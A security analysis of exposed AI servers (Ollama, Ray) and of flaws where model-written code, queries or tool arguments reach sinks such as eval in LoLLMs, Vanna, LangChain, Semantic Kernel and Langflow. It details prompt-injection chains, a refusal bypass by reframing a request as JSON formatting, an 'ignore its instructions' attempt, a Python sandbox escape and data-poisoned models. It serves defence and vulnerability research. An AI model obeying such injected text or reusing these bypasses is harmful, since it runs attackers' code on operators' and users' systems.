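About half of those hosts were probably honeypots, decoy servers that security researchers run to imitate a real tool and record what visitors do. Censys found that over 70% of the Ollama hosts in one large Amazon network appeared to offer 49 or more services each, while no host at Hetzner, another hosting company, offered more than 26. Censys removed every host with over 45 services, which left about 10,600. It then sent two harmless questions to every model that these servers listed, and about 1,500 servers answered at least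 one. The number of "exposed" servers is therefore 21,100, 10,600 or 1,500, depending on the definition.

Hou and colleagues don't describe removing honeypots (decoy servers) from their data. Honeypots that answer readily would raise both the total and the share of services that replied, so the count of 155,423 is best treated as an upper figure that includes anything that looked like Ollama in FOFA's index.

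The largest total comes from SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with Censys. It recorded 175,108 different Ollama hosts over 293 days, but this is a running total, and 36% of the hosts appeared only once. A home computer can disappear when its owner switches it off, or return under a new address and be counted twice. About 23,000 hosts stayed reachable and produced most of the observations. That number is more useful for estimating how many Ollama servers are open at a given time, and it is close to Censys's single-day count before likely honeypots were removed.

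The studies also disagree on where the servers are, because each search method covers a different part of the internet. Of the servers Cisco found, 36.6% were in the United States and 22.5% in China, whereas The Hacker News (2026) reports that a little over 30% of the hosts SentinelLABS found were in China, the largest share of any country.

SentinelLABS also reports that 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling. In Ollama, this label means only that a model can write a request for a tool in the expected format. A scan of the server can't show whether any application would carry out the request, or which tools that application has, so SentinelLABS goes too far when it interprets the label as the ability to execute code and use outside systems.

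### Scanning and test questions

Honeypots make real servers harder to count, but they provide much of the evidence about attacks. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 sessions on its imitation Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. It calls all of them attack sessions, though most were much milder than that sounds.

Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of the sessions, or 88%, in eleven days from 28 December. They tried more than 73 model names, asking questions such as how many states the United States has. GreyNoise thinks the sender was looking for badly configured servers that give access to paid models, and used dull questions to avoid raising an alarm. It attributes the scan to a professional attacker because both addresses had a long history of attempts to exploit known flaws. The inference is reasonable, but the questions alone would have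 cost a real server's owner very little.

A smaller campaign tried to misuse Ollama's function for downloading models. The function fetches a model from an address in the request, so an outsider can try to make the server contact a machine of their choice, possibly one inside a private network. The people behind the campaign used a service that reports when a server has made such a connection. GreyNoise judged that they were probably security researchers or people seeking rewards for reporting flaws. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* described similar attempts over three weeks in spring 2026.

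Scanners also respond quickly to news of a flaw. PraisonAI, an open-source framework for running several agents together, included an older server program with authentication off by default. Anyone who could reach the server could list the agents and send them messages. The flaw, CVE-2026-44338, affected versions 2.5.6 to 4.6.33, according to The Hacker News (2026), and version 4.6.34 fixed it.

GitHub published the advisory at 13:56 UTC on 11 May 2026. Three hours and 44 minutes later, Sysdig, a cloud security company with monitoring systems at several hosting providers, recorded the first request aimed at the vulnerable endpoint. The program that sent it identified itself as "CVE-Detector/1.0". Either a researcher or a criminal could have been running it, and a probe only checks whether the flaw is there. But an operator who installs updates once a week would have left the server open for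 days after strangers began looking for the flaw.

### Using other people's models

Some attackers appear to scan for open model servers as part of a business. Attackers who find one can use its computing time for their own requests or sell that access to others, a practice security companies call LLMjacking. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) connects this practice to an online marketplace that advertises more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40 to 60%.

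Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, whose honeypots recorded 35,000 sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. They describe how automated scanners first compile lists of open model servers. Usually two to eight hours later, systems linked to the marketplace test what those servers offer and how good the replies are. The marketplace then sells the access to customers, who can pay with cryptocurrency or PayPal.

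The evidence for the marketplace and for the tests is direct, but the link between them is partly circumstantial. A honeypot can record someone testing a server but not a later sale of access to it. The number of sessions also can't be added to GreyNoise's, because both companies may have recorded some of the same activity. One of the two addresses behind GreyNoise's 80,469 sessions is in the network range that Cohen and Fogel associate with the marketplace.

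When attackers use an open server that runs a local model, the operator pays for the electricity and loses GPU time. If the server passes requests to a commercial model, each request can add to the operator's bill. SentinelLABS mentions spam, phishing and disinformation as other possible uses of open servers, but doesn't report observing them on the hosts in its study.

Pillar's honeypots also attracted scans for MCP servers, which made up 60% of the traffic by late January. An MCP server may give access to files, databases or a command shell, so a successful intruder could do much more than use computing time. Cohen and Fogel attribute these scans to a different group and interpret them as preparation for moving deeper into company networks, although they report only reconnaissance.

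### Running code and stealing data on Ray clusters

The strongest evidence of damage concerns Ray, whose job interface accepted commands without a login by design. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe two waves of attacks that their company, Oligo Security, investigated. Oligo reported the first in March 2024, after seeing exploitation from late 2023. Attackers had taken over thousands of exposed servers, mined cryptocurrency on them, and stolen passwords and other secrets.

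Oligo discovered the second campaign in early November 2025 and found signs that it may have begun in September 2024. The attackers submitted their own programs as Ray jobs and used Ray's normal scheduling functions to run them on every machine in a cluster. In one case, an attacker kept a remote command line open for 22 hours. Oligo saw the attackers' commands and the results in the job histories of compromised clusters. These records are much firmer evidence than a honeypot session because they show code running on real victims' machines.

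Most of the computing time went to mining cryptocurrency. The attackers' software measured a cluster's resources and took about 60% of them, which left enough for the owner's work to continue. It also hid its GPU use from Ray's dashboard, so busy GPUs appeared idle. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. Several groups competed for the same clusters, shutting down each other's mining programs and blocking each other's connections.

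Attackers who controlled a cluster could also read whatever its jobs could read. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that attackers stole database credentials, including some that gave full control of a live application's database. On another machine, Oligo found an attached drive holding 240 GB of a company's source code, models and training data. The attackers could have copied these files, but Oligo doesn't show that they did.

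The attackers used some clusters to flood other websites with connections, and some to search for more Ray servers to infect. Removing their accounts on code-hosting sites slowed them only briefly. On 5 November, GitLab closed the account they used to distribute their software, and by the 10th they had moved to GitHub. When GitHub blocked them on the 17th, they opened another account within two hours.

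Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo report more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Hou and colleagues found only 365 Ray Serve installations in April 2025, but Ray Serve is one component of Ray, while Oligo counted Ray dashboards in general. Oligo acknowledges that some of the 230,000 servers are honeypots. It confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised and did not say how large that portion was.

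## How does text written by a model come to be run as code?

The attackers who took over Ray clusters connected to the tool and gave it their own programs to run. When an application runs model output without checking it, an attacker can get the same result without connecting to the function that runs the code. The attacker only has to get some text into the model's input. The application then extracts code, a query or a function call from the model's reply and passes it to a sink, the function that runs it.

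### From a question to a function call

The calculator in LoLLMs, where Reiner found CVE-2024-6982, is a simple example. LoLLMs starts each session by giving the model a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that come before anything the user types. This prompt lists the functions the model may use, including `calculate`, which takes a mathematical expression. It also tells the model to call a function by writing its name and parameters in JSON, a common text format for structured data.

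When a user asks for a sum, the model includes in its reply a JSON block that gives a function name and parameters. LoLLMs searches the reply for blocks labelled as function calls or as JSON, and for unlabelled blocks, and skips any that aren't valid JSON. It looks up each function name in its own list and calls the matching function with the model's parameters. For a sum, that function is `calculate`, which passes the expression to `eval`. The model then uses the result to write its final answer.

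This parser checks only the form of a reply, so it can't distinguish a reply meant to call a function from one meant to show the user what a call looks like. Reiner exploited this. He first asked an OpenAI model to calculate a malicious expression, then to write out the matching function call, and it refused both times. He then asked for help formatting some JSON. The model helped, and LoLLMs found the JSON block in the reply and ran it.

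As a safeguard, `calculate` removed Python's built-in functions and allowed only names from the mathematics library. Reiner got around this with a known technique, which starts from an ordinary Python object and follows the links between Python's types until it reaches something that can load other modules. His code then created a file on the server.

### Who can influence the reply

In Reiner's test, the harmful output came from the user's own prompt. *Generative AI Models* (2024) gives a similar example, a website that solves mathematical problems by having a model write code and then running it. A visitor could get the model to write code that encrypts a connected database or returns its contents. The website would then run that code on its server, where the visitor has no right to run programs.

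Harmful instructions can also come from a document or web page that the model reads, which is called indirect prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) demonstrated this on Bing Chat and other systems. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes how instructions hidden in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, can steer a coding agent into accessing sensitive data with a developer's permissions. An agent that can also run commands could receive instructions to run them in the same way.

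A model can also write something harmful by mistake, without an attacker, as the table assistant's model might. LangChain's *Security policy* advises developers to assume that a model will at some point do anything its credentials allow. If a database account can delete data, the model using it may delete data. CVE records are a poor guide to how often such mistakes happen, because they describe flaws that an attacker could exploit, and an operator who loses a table to a badly written query is more likely to restore a backup than to request a CVE.

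The harmful text reaches the sink, the code that runs it, in every case, but these origins call for different defences. A login limits who can type a prompt but doesn't stop a poisoned document, and a filter that looks for malicious instructions won't catch harmful text produced by mistake.

### Python code

LlamaIndex is a framework for connecting models to an organisation's data. Its PandasQueryEngine answers questions about a table by having a model write Python code and then running it. OSV's *CVE-2023-39662* (2023) scores the resulting flaw 9.8. The entry's one-sentence description says that a remote attacker can execute arbitrary code through `exec`, but doesn't mention a model.

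The records also differ on which versions are affected. OSV lists 0.7.13 and earlier, while Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Execution Affecting llama-index package, versions [,0.9.5)* (2023) includes everything before 0.9.5. An operator running a version in between should assume it is affected.

Vanna.AI, a Python library for querying a database in ordinary language, has a similar but much better documented flaw (CVE-2024-5565). JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) traces a user's question to `exec`. A model turns the question into a query in SQL, the usual database language, and Vanna runs it. By default, Vanna then asks the model for Python code to chart the results. This second prompt contains the question, the SQL query and the names and types of the columns in the result. Vanna extracts the code from the reply and passes it to `exec`.

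The SQL step, which JFrog's researchers had expected to be the dangerous part, at first blocked their attack. When they told the model to ignore its instructions, it replied with a joke, which the database rejected because it wasn't valid SQL. They then asked for a valid query that contained further instructions as text. The database accepted it, and Vanna copied the query into the chart prompt. The model followed the instructions and added the researchers' code to the chart code, and Vanna ran both. The added code only listed the files in the current folder, but it could have been any Python program.

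The database's syntax check didn't help here, because the text was harmless as SQL and became dangerous only in the next prompt. But the chart prompt doesn't include the table's rows, so someone who could only write a delivery note, like the customer in the table assistant example, couldn't have gotten text to the model at this step.

Tong Liu found the Vanna flaw independently, so it has a second identifier, CVE-2024-5826. Liu also appears to have found the LlamaIndex flaw, since Snyk credits the discovery to Lyutoon, his GitHub username. Vanna's maintainer responded to JFrog's report by publishing a hardening guide, which leaves users to protect their own installations.

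### Database queries

A graph database stores items and the relationships between them, such as customers and the products they bought. LangChain's GraphCypherQAChain answers questions about such a database by having a model write a query in Cypher, a language for graph databases. LangChain 0.2.5 has a flaw in this component, recorded as CVE-2024-8309.

In a later version of LangChain's source code, the component puts the user's question into a prompt along with a description of the database's structure. It removes any formatting marks around the query in the model's reply and sends the query to the database. It then keeps the first ten results and has a model phrase an answer from them.

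The limit of ten results applies only after the database has run the query, so it can't prevent a deletion. The component also has an optional corrector, off by default, which compares the query with the relationships in the database. A query that deletes every customer record could still pass this check. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-8309* (2024), an attacker could steal or change data, delete all of it, or reach other customers' data in a shared system.

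NVD's *CVE-2024-8309* (2024) lists SQL injection as one of the weaknesses behind the flaw, but that label doesn't fit exactly. In ordinary SQL injection, a programmer writes a query with a gap for a value, and an attacker supplies a value that the database interprets as part of the query. The programmer can prevent this by sending the value to the database separately from the query. That doesn't work for GraphCypherQAChain, because the model writes the whole query.

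### Web pages

A chat interface usually converts a model's reply into HTML, the language of web pages, to display tables and headings. If the reply contains a script and the interface doesn't neutralise it, the user's browser runs it. Security engineers call this cross-site scripting (XSS). In a stored XSS attack, the application saves the script and delivers it again whenever someone opens the affected page.

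OSV's *CVE-2024-1602* (2024) describes a stored XSS flaw in the web interface of LoLLMs, separate from the one in its calculator. The interface didn't sanitize the model's output properly, so an attacker could run a script in a user's browser. The script could then send a request to a LoLLMs endpoint that runs code, giving the attacker a remote command line. A developer who thinks of the chat window as only a display could easily miss this route to the server.

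### A search filter in Semantic Kernel

Unlike LoLLMs, modern agents usually call tools through schemas. The developer gives each tool a schema, which lists its parameters and their types, and the model fills in the values. The model no longer writes a program, but a value it supplies can still become part of one. This happened in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. In May 2026, Microsoft described two flaws that its researchers had found there, both since fixed.

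To demonstrate the first (CVE-2026-26030), the researchers built an agent that finds hotels. The hotel records were in Semantic Kernel's In-Memory Vector Store, which holds each record with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the record's meaning. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls the search tool and sets the `city` parameter to "Paris". The tool discards hotels in other cities, then ranks the rest by how closely their embeddings match the request.

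The first of these steps uses a filter. Semantic Kernel's developers had redesigned filters in June 2025. In the old design, a programmer called a function such as `equal_to` and passed it the field and the value as separate arguments. The new design used lambda expressions, which are single-line Python functions. Microsoft (2025) promoted them as more expressive and easier to check in a programmer's editor, and both advantages are real when a programmer writes the filter.

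In the hotel agent, though, no programmer could write the filter in advance, since the city depends on the user's question. The search tool's default code therefore built the filter while the program was running, by inserting the model's value into the text of a lambda expression:

```python
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
```

The tool then ran this text with `eval` to turn it into a working function. It was meant to compare each hotel's city with a word, and the model was meant to choose only the word. But the default code didn't escape the value, which means marking its special characters so that Python treats them as ordinary text. Even an innocent question about the Italian city of L'Aquila would have caused trouble:

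```python
lambda x: x.city == 'L'Aquila'
```

The apostrophe ends the string after the L, and Python tries to read the rest as code. Here this would cause only a syntax error, but an attacker who can influence the model's choice of city can put valid code after the apostrophe, and `eval` will run it. The schema doesn't prevent this, because it requires only that the city be a string.

The developers had anticipated that a filter might contain harmful code. Before running a filter, Semantic Kernel parsed it into a syntax tree, a structured representation of its parts, and rejected anything that wasn't a lambda expression. It then searched the tree for names on a list of dangerous ones, and ran the filter without access to Python's built-in functions.

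Microsoft's researchers got past all three measures. They put their code inside a valid lambda expression and used names that weren't on the list. They started from an ordinary object and worked through Python's types to a component that imports modules, so they didn't need the built-in functions. Reiner had used essentially the same technique against LoLLMs in 2024, before Semantic Kernel introduced its lambda filters. With a single prompt to the hotel agent, Microsoft's researchers opened the calculator program on the computer running it.

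Version 1.39.4 of the Python package fixed the flaw. Microsoft describes four layers in the fix:

- An allowlist (a list of permitted items) limits filters to safe kinds of expression, such as comparisons, arithmetic and fixed values.
- A second allowlist limits which functions a filter may call.
- A blocklist rejects attributes that lead into Python's system of types.
- The only name that may stand alone is the lambda's own parameter, `x` in the hotel example.

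Other descriptions of the fix are narrower. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) refers to a code change that blocks dangerous attribute names, and Miggo's *CVE-2026-26030*, which analyses that change, also finds only a new blocklist. The other layers may have come from separate changes. This matters because a blocklist works only if its author has thought of every dangerous name, and the original check failed because its author had not. Operators need the upgrade either way.

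Microsoft's four layers don't include escaping the value. If the tool still inserts the value as before, a manipulated city value could no longer run a program, but it might change which hotels the filter returns, since comparisons and "or" conditions are still allowed. The old design avoided this problem by keeping the value separate, though structured filters can fail too. Spring's *CVE-2026-40967* (2026) describes a flaw in Spring AI, a Java framework. The code that translated structured filters into database queries didn't always escape the values, so an attacker could alter the query.

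MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum score of 10. The flaw affected only agents that used the In-Memory Vector Store with the default search filter. An attacker needs some access to the agent, such as that of a user of the table assistant, but the analyst judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component. The record listed no known exploitation on 20 February 2026, the day after its publication.

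### A file path chosen by the model

The second Semantic Kernel flaw (CVE-2026-25592) came from a file-download helper, not an `eval` call. The framework has a plugin that lets a model write Python code and run it in a sandbox on Microsoft's cloud. Helper functions on the agent's own machine move files into and out of this sandbox. In the .NET version, a developer had accidentally marked the download helper as a tool for the model, so the model could call it and choose where on the machine to save the file.

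Microsoft's demonstration used two injected instructions. The first had the model create a harmful script inside the sandbox, where it could not damage the agent's machine. The second had the model download the script into the Windows startup folder, so that it would run the next time a user signed in. The sandbox worked properly, but the download helper let the model write files outside it.

In both the Python and .NET versions, a manipulated model could also upload any file on the machine, such as one holding login keys, to the sandbox.

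Microsoft fixed the download flaw by removing the mark, so the model can no longer call the function. It also added a check that resolves the requested path to its true location and allows only permitted folders. This check protects developers who call the function from their own code. NVD's *CVE-2026-25592 Detail* gives 1.71.0 as the first fixed version. It suggests that operators who can't upgrade add a filter that checks the file path in each call to the upload and download functions against a list of permitted paths.

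MCP servers offer many tools whose parameters can reach a sink like this. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) studies cases in which a server inserts a tool's arguments into a shell command. It assumes that the server isn't on the internet and that the attacker can influence only the text an agent reads. The attack can still work if the agent passes the attacker's text to the tool as an argument. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) points out that models are a new source of untrusted input for old sinks. Programs that search code for paths from this input to a sink can therefore build on earlier methods.

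### A hostile model server

In all these cases, the attacker manipulates a legitimate model. But an application may also connect to a model server that the attacker runs, and then the attacker can write the replies directly.

Open WebUI allowed such an attack through Direct Connections, a feature that lets users connect the chat page to model servers of their choice. An attacker sets up a server that uses the usual protocol and advertises it, perhaps as free access to a well-known model. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1729*, the attack begins when a user who has added the server sends it any message. The server's reply contains an event, a special message that the chat page treats as an instruction to run a script. The script can steal the token that proves the user's identity to Open WebUI, and in the reported test that token never expired.

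With the token, the attacker can take over the account. If the account belongs to an administrator, the attacker can also add a Python extension and run code on the Open WebUI server. The attacker's server doesn't need a model, since a short program that always sends the same reply would be enough.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-64496* notes that Direct Connections is off by default, so the attacker has to get an administrator to turn it on and a user to add the malicious address. Both are plausible in an organisation that likes to try new models. Version 0.6.35 fixed the flaw.

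Running a model on one's own machine removes the risk of a hostile server, but the model may still be compromised. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) describes how attackers can poison the data used for a model's later training, or a saved copy of the model. A coding agent built on the compromised model may then run harmful code even if its prompt contains no malicious text.

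### Why instructions to the model don't close the path

Developers often try to prevent these attacks in the system prompt, for example by telling the model never to write dangerous code. This can reduce accidents and may stop a careless attacker. But a model can't reliably distinguish its developer's instructions from an attacker's, so JFrog concludes that developers shouldn't rely on the system prompt for security.

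Vanna's prompt for charts included an instruction to respond only with Python code. JFrog's attack didn't violate this instruction, because the harmful code it added was also Python. A stricter prompt might have blocked this version of the attack, but the program would still have run whatever the model returned.

A model that resists manipulation better is worth having. The tests on LoLLMs and Vanna used models from 2024, so they don't show how often a current model would comply. But even a low rate of failure can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

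```
1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't. An attacker can learn from each refusal, as Reiner did, while an operator may notice the failures and block the account.

A model may also lack the information it would need to refuse. In Reiner's third attempt, the request to format some JSON was reasonable, and the danger came from a parser that treated the example as a command. Better judgement about harmful requests helps less when a request looks harmless and the model's input doesn't show what the program will do with the answer. Operators can also change models, and LoLLMs works with many, so its developers can't assume that everyone will use one that refuses.

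Microsoft concludes that developers should treat any tool parameter a model can influence as if an attacker had written it. For the hotel agent, that means treating the city as untrusted text, even though the request came from a trusted employee and passed through a model that was working properly.

### When running generated code is the purpose

Some developers would object that many of these products exist to run what a model writes, so a report that GraphCypherQAChain runs model-written queries describes intended behavior rather than a flaw. Vanna can't draw a custom chart without running chart code. LangChain's *Build a Question Answering application over a Graph Database* states that such an application requires running model-generated queries, and that narrow database permissions reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

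LangChain's current rules for vulnerability reports similarly treat prompt injection as a vulnerability only when it can be used to exploit an actual flaw in the framework's code. The stated reason is that frameworks aren't designed to protect against a manipulated model. Under such a rule, the Semantic Kernel filter would count as a vulnerability because a search for hotels should never run a program, but a manipulated query in GraphCypherQAChain probably wouldn't count.

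The severity ratings for CVE-2024-8309 reflect this disagreement. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-8309* (2024) gives a score of 9.8, while OSV gives 4.9. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-8309* rates the impact as low, partly because LangChain's documentation tells developers to restrict the database account and an attacker needs an endpoint that accepts users' input. OSV's score assumes only a low loss of availability, even though its own description includes deletion of all the data. How much an attack exposes depends largely on the installation, ranging from very little if the database account can only read a public catalogue to everything if it is an administrator's account.

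LangChain has a good reason to leave some of this to application developers, who know what is in the database and who will ask the questions, but the framework's own developers choose the defaults. The later version of GraphCypherQAChain won't start until the application developer sets the option `allow_dangerous_requests` to true. This makes the risk harder for the developer to overlook, though the people whose data is in the database never see the warning. The setting doesn't restrict the queries, and a developer can copy it from an example without narrowing the account's permissions.

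Running a model's output as code is generally a vulnerability if it lets someone do something they couldn't already do. JFrog notes that people can use Vanna in a Jupyter notebook, on a web server or through a bot in the workplace chat program Slack. Someone who asks for a chart in their own notebook can already run any Python code there, so a malicious prompt gains them nothing. A colleague who asks the Slack bot for a chart can't otherwise run code on the machine behind it. The same prompt would let them do so, which makes the charting feature a vulnerability there unless something confines the code.

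Whether the notebook's `exec` call is a flaw also depends on what enters the prompt. If the owner adds a tool that reads web pages, the author of a page may be able to influence the code. The call is then a flaw, because that author had no access to the notebook before. Mistakes by the model need a slightly different test, since no one gains any power from them. The test is whether the owner would accept the worst thing the code could do with its permissions, such as overwriting the only copy of a file.

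## How do the two faults differ in cause, and what happens when one tool has both?

The job runner and the table assistant both end by calling `exec`, so an attacker who reaches that call can do the same damage with either. But the job runner is vulnerable because its author never decided who may call it, whereas the table assistant's author never decided what the model's text may do.

| Point of comparison | Unauthenticated capability access | Unvalidated execution of model output |
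|---|---|---|
| Missing decision | Who may call the function | What the text may do |
| Wrongly trusted | The network and everyone on it | The model and everyone whose text it reads |
| Who can trigger it | Anyone who can connect | Anyone who can get text into the prompt, or the model by mistake |
| Can exist without a model | Yes | No |
| Closest CWE entries | CWE-306 | CWE-94, CWE-1426 |

Who can trigger the flaw also affects what an investigator finds in the logs after an attack. The job runner's log would show a request from an unfamiliar address, while the table assistant's would show an employee asking for the month's total, because the customer's instructions arrived days earlier in an order.

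The CWE entries don't separate the faults as cleanly as the table does, because analysts also use CWE-94 for functions that run code sent directly by a caller. The job runner could reasonably get both CWE-94 and CWE-306.

### A test in two parts

A more reliable way to tell the faults apart is to imagine a perfect remedy for each. A perfect login identifies every caller on every route into the tool and admits only people the operator has approved. Perfect confinement lets model output do only what its task requires, whatever the model writes. A flaw is unauthenticated capability access if a perfect login would remove it, and unvalidated execution of model output if perfect confinement would.

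A perfect login would fix the job runner. The company's engineers could still run any code they liked, but the service is meant for that. Confining model output would change nothing, because the service has no model.

The table assistant gives the opposite result. Its login is already sound, but it doesn't stop the customer's delivery note, which arrives inside the order data. Perfect confinement would let the generated code read the orders and return an answer, but would prevent it from overwriting the file or contacting another machine. The note could still make the model report a wrong total, because confinement limits what the code can do but doesn't ensure that the answer is correct.

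Suppose someone deletes the login check from the table assistant. Restoring the login would stop strangers from asking questions but leave the problem with the delivery note. Confinement would stop harmful code from either source, but strangers could still read the company's orders and run up its bill for the model. A tool has both faults when either remedy alone would leave part of the problem in place.

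Many flaws are neither of these faults. For example, a tool might let a logged-in user open another user's files by changing a number in a web address. The login worked and no model output was involved, but the tool didn't check whether the user was authorized to open those files.

### Vulnerabilities that need a model

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) divide published vulnerabilities in a similar way in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*. They call a vulnerability "LLM-in-the-loop" if something the model does triggers it. The model may write code or a query that reaches a sink, choose a tool or its arguments, or produce text that other software displays or parses unsafely. An "LLM-ecosystem" vulnerability is also in software that uses a model, but an attack doesn't depend on the model's actions. One of their examples is a flaw in Open WebUI that lets an ordinary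 request write files where it shouldn't.

They started with 230 open-source components listed by Huntr, a platform that pays people for reporting flaws in AI software, and collected 2,888 vulnerabilities from public databases. Five researchers labelled each vulnerability independently, then discussed disagreements. They judged 2,772 to be unrelated to language models. Of the remaining 116, 41 were in-the-loop vulnerabilities and 75 were ecosystem vulnerabilities.

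Of the 41 vulnerabilities, 20 involved generated code or expressions, seven involved database queries, and seven involved an agent's choice of tool or arguments. The other seven came from displaying or parsing a model's output. About two thirds had CWE labels for injection, including CWE-94. Just over half were critical, a larger share than among ecosystem vulnerabilities. The paper gives the gap as 15.5 percentage points in one place and 28.8 in another.

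The in-the-loop group closely matches unvalidated execution of model output. The ecosystem group is much broader than unauthenticated capability access, since it includes flaws that attackers can exploit only with an account and flaws that only exhaust a server's resources. Ma and colleagues don't consider whether a login would have helped. They would classify the table assistant as in-the-loop whether or not it required a login, so the label wouldn't show that strangers could use it.

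### How well AI agents repair each kind

Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI could fix these vulnerabilities. They paired five repair agents, programs that use a model to find and change faulty code, with four models. They gave each of the 20 combinations a description of a vulnerability without its solution. A repair counted as successful only if the program still built, blocked several variants of the attack and kept its normal functions.

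The researchers tested attacks that depended on a model's reply by replaying fixed malicious replies instead of calling a live model, so the tests measured whether the surrounding program had become safe, not whether a particular model would refuse.

On average, the combinations of agent and model repaired 25.8% of in-the-loop vulnerabilities and about 36.6% of ecosystem ones, but the gap varied a lot between combinations. The agent OpenHands with DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired 17 of 41 in-the-loop vulnerabilities (41%) and 45 of 75 ecosystem ones (60%). With GPT-5.2-Codex, the same agent repaired 22 of 41 (54%) and 42 of 75 (56%). Newer models would probably do better on both kinds.

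Repair rates also varied by the kind of sink. OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex repaired 15 of 20 flaws involving generated code, but only two of seven involving queries and two of seven involving an agent's actions. A call to `exec` is easy to find, whereas a database query may be harmful or harmless depending on its meaning. Fifteen of the 20 combinations repaired none of the flaws in how model output is displayed, though the dataset has only four.

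To check whether something else explained the gap, Ma and colleagues fitted a regression for *p*, the probability of a successful repair:

```
log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βS + other factors
```

S is 1 for an in-the-loop vulnerability and 0 for an ecosystem one. The odds ratio, e^β, is the odds of success for an in-the-loop vulnerability divided by the odds for an ecosystem one. Without other factors, the ratio was 0.58, which lowers a 37% chance of success to about 25%. Adjusting separately for the agent, programming language, severity or year barely changed the ratio. Adjusting for all of them together raised it to 0.78, but the paper gives no margin of error for that figure. Other differences between the groups may therefore explain some of the gap, and the rest could be partly due to chance.

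The failed repairs are more useful to developers than the averages. Depending on the agent, 27% to 44% of failed attempts kept the program working but still allowed an attack. Another 11% to 25% blocked the attacks but broke normal use.

In a LlamaIndex flaw, CVE-2024-12911, model-written SQL could create files by attaching a new database. One agent's patch searched the query for dangerous words, so it also rejected harmless queries that contained a name such as "attach". LlamaIndex's developers instead used SQLite's built-in permission check, which blocks the action itself and still allows ordinary reading. In ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface, an agent neutralised HTML on one path to the screen but missed another. The developers' patch cleaned the text at the point of display, which every message passes through.

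Both successful patches put the control at the sink. The developers' patches for in-the-loop vulnerabilities also changed more code than those for ecosystem vulnerabilities, with a median of 43 lines against 14. The ecosystem group includes many flaws other than missing logins, so its median doesn't show how many lines it takes to fix a missing login.

### Model files that contain code

Loading a model file can run a program, even though the file looks like data. Some files use pickle, the format behind the LMCache flaw. Other models come with separate Python files. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model with a new design may need these files because a standard library lacks the code to use its weights. If the user sets an option such as `trust_remote_code`, the library downloads the files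 and runs them with the user's permissions.

Siddiq and colleagues examined around 45,000 repositories containing custom code on five model-sharing platforms. They describe how an attacker could upload an altered copy of a popular model, take over a trusted developer's account, or tamper with the files during download.

Neither part of the test catches unsafe model loading. The person loading the model is a legitimate user, so a login on the tool would let them in. Confining the model's output would come too late, because the code in the model file runs before the model produces any output. Ma and colleagues therefore put this flaw in the ecosystem group. As with model output, the operator has to treat the file as an untrusted program, but the defence has to cover the loading step.

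If a model server lets unknown callers choose which file to load, adding a login would keep strangers from using the dangerous function, but an employee could still load a malicious model by mistake.

### Templates that run expressions

A template is text with gaps for a program to fill, like a form letter. Some template systems also evaluate expressions inside the text, so someone who can write part of the template may be able to run code. Security engineers call this template injection.

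Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) describes a related flaw in Langflow, the workflow builder with automatic login. A logged-in user could run operating system commands by exploiting how Langflow evaluated its workflow templates, even after the operator had disabled custom code (CVE-2026-19295). Neither requiring a login nor confining model output would remove this flaw, because the attacker is a logged-in user who supplies the text.

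If a model supplied the same text, as it did for Semantic Kernel's search filter, confinement would remove the flaw. The line of code that runs the text may be identical whatever the source, so classifying such a flaw requires tracing where the text comes from.

### MCP settings that name a command

In Bifrost, an unknown caller could set the command for a stdio MCP server, so a perfect login would have removed the flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-17623* (2026) describes a similar weakness in Langflow that requires an account. Langflow didn't properly check the command, so anyone with a suitable account could run their own, and a better login wouldn't prevent this. The operator needs to limit who can change the command, and the program needs to limit which commands it accepts.

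Attackers could exploit other flaws without an account. OSV's *CVE-2026-12940* (2026) reports that attackers could run code without logging in, through the part of Langflow that starts MCP servers, because its list of forbidden settings was incomplete. AhnLab's *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory* lists a way to bypass a restriction meant to let only callers on the same machine create MCP settings.

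None of these attacks involves a model. But if an agent had permission to edit its own MCP settings, a malicious web page could prompt it to save a command there, and the application would run that command even if every human user had logged in correctly.

### Langflow's code checker

Langflow has had flaws of nearly all these kinds. Its users build AI workflows, called flows, by connecting components on a screen. Each component is written in Python, and users can write their own, so the server has to run code that users supply. IBM handles reports of vulnerabilities in the project.

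The history begins with a Langflow function that checks a component's code for errors. It should only have read the code, but it also executed the function definitions in it. Python runs some parts of a definition immediately, such as expressions that set default values, although it doesn't run the function's body until the function is called. An attacker could therefore get code placed there to run just by submitting it to be checked.

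In versions before 1.3.0, the checker accepted requests from anyone. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) shows that two organisations attributed this flaw to different causes. The security company VulnCheck labelled it CWE-306, missing authentication, while NVD labelled it CWE-94, code injection. Both labels are defensible because the function ran code it should only have read, and did so without requiring a login.

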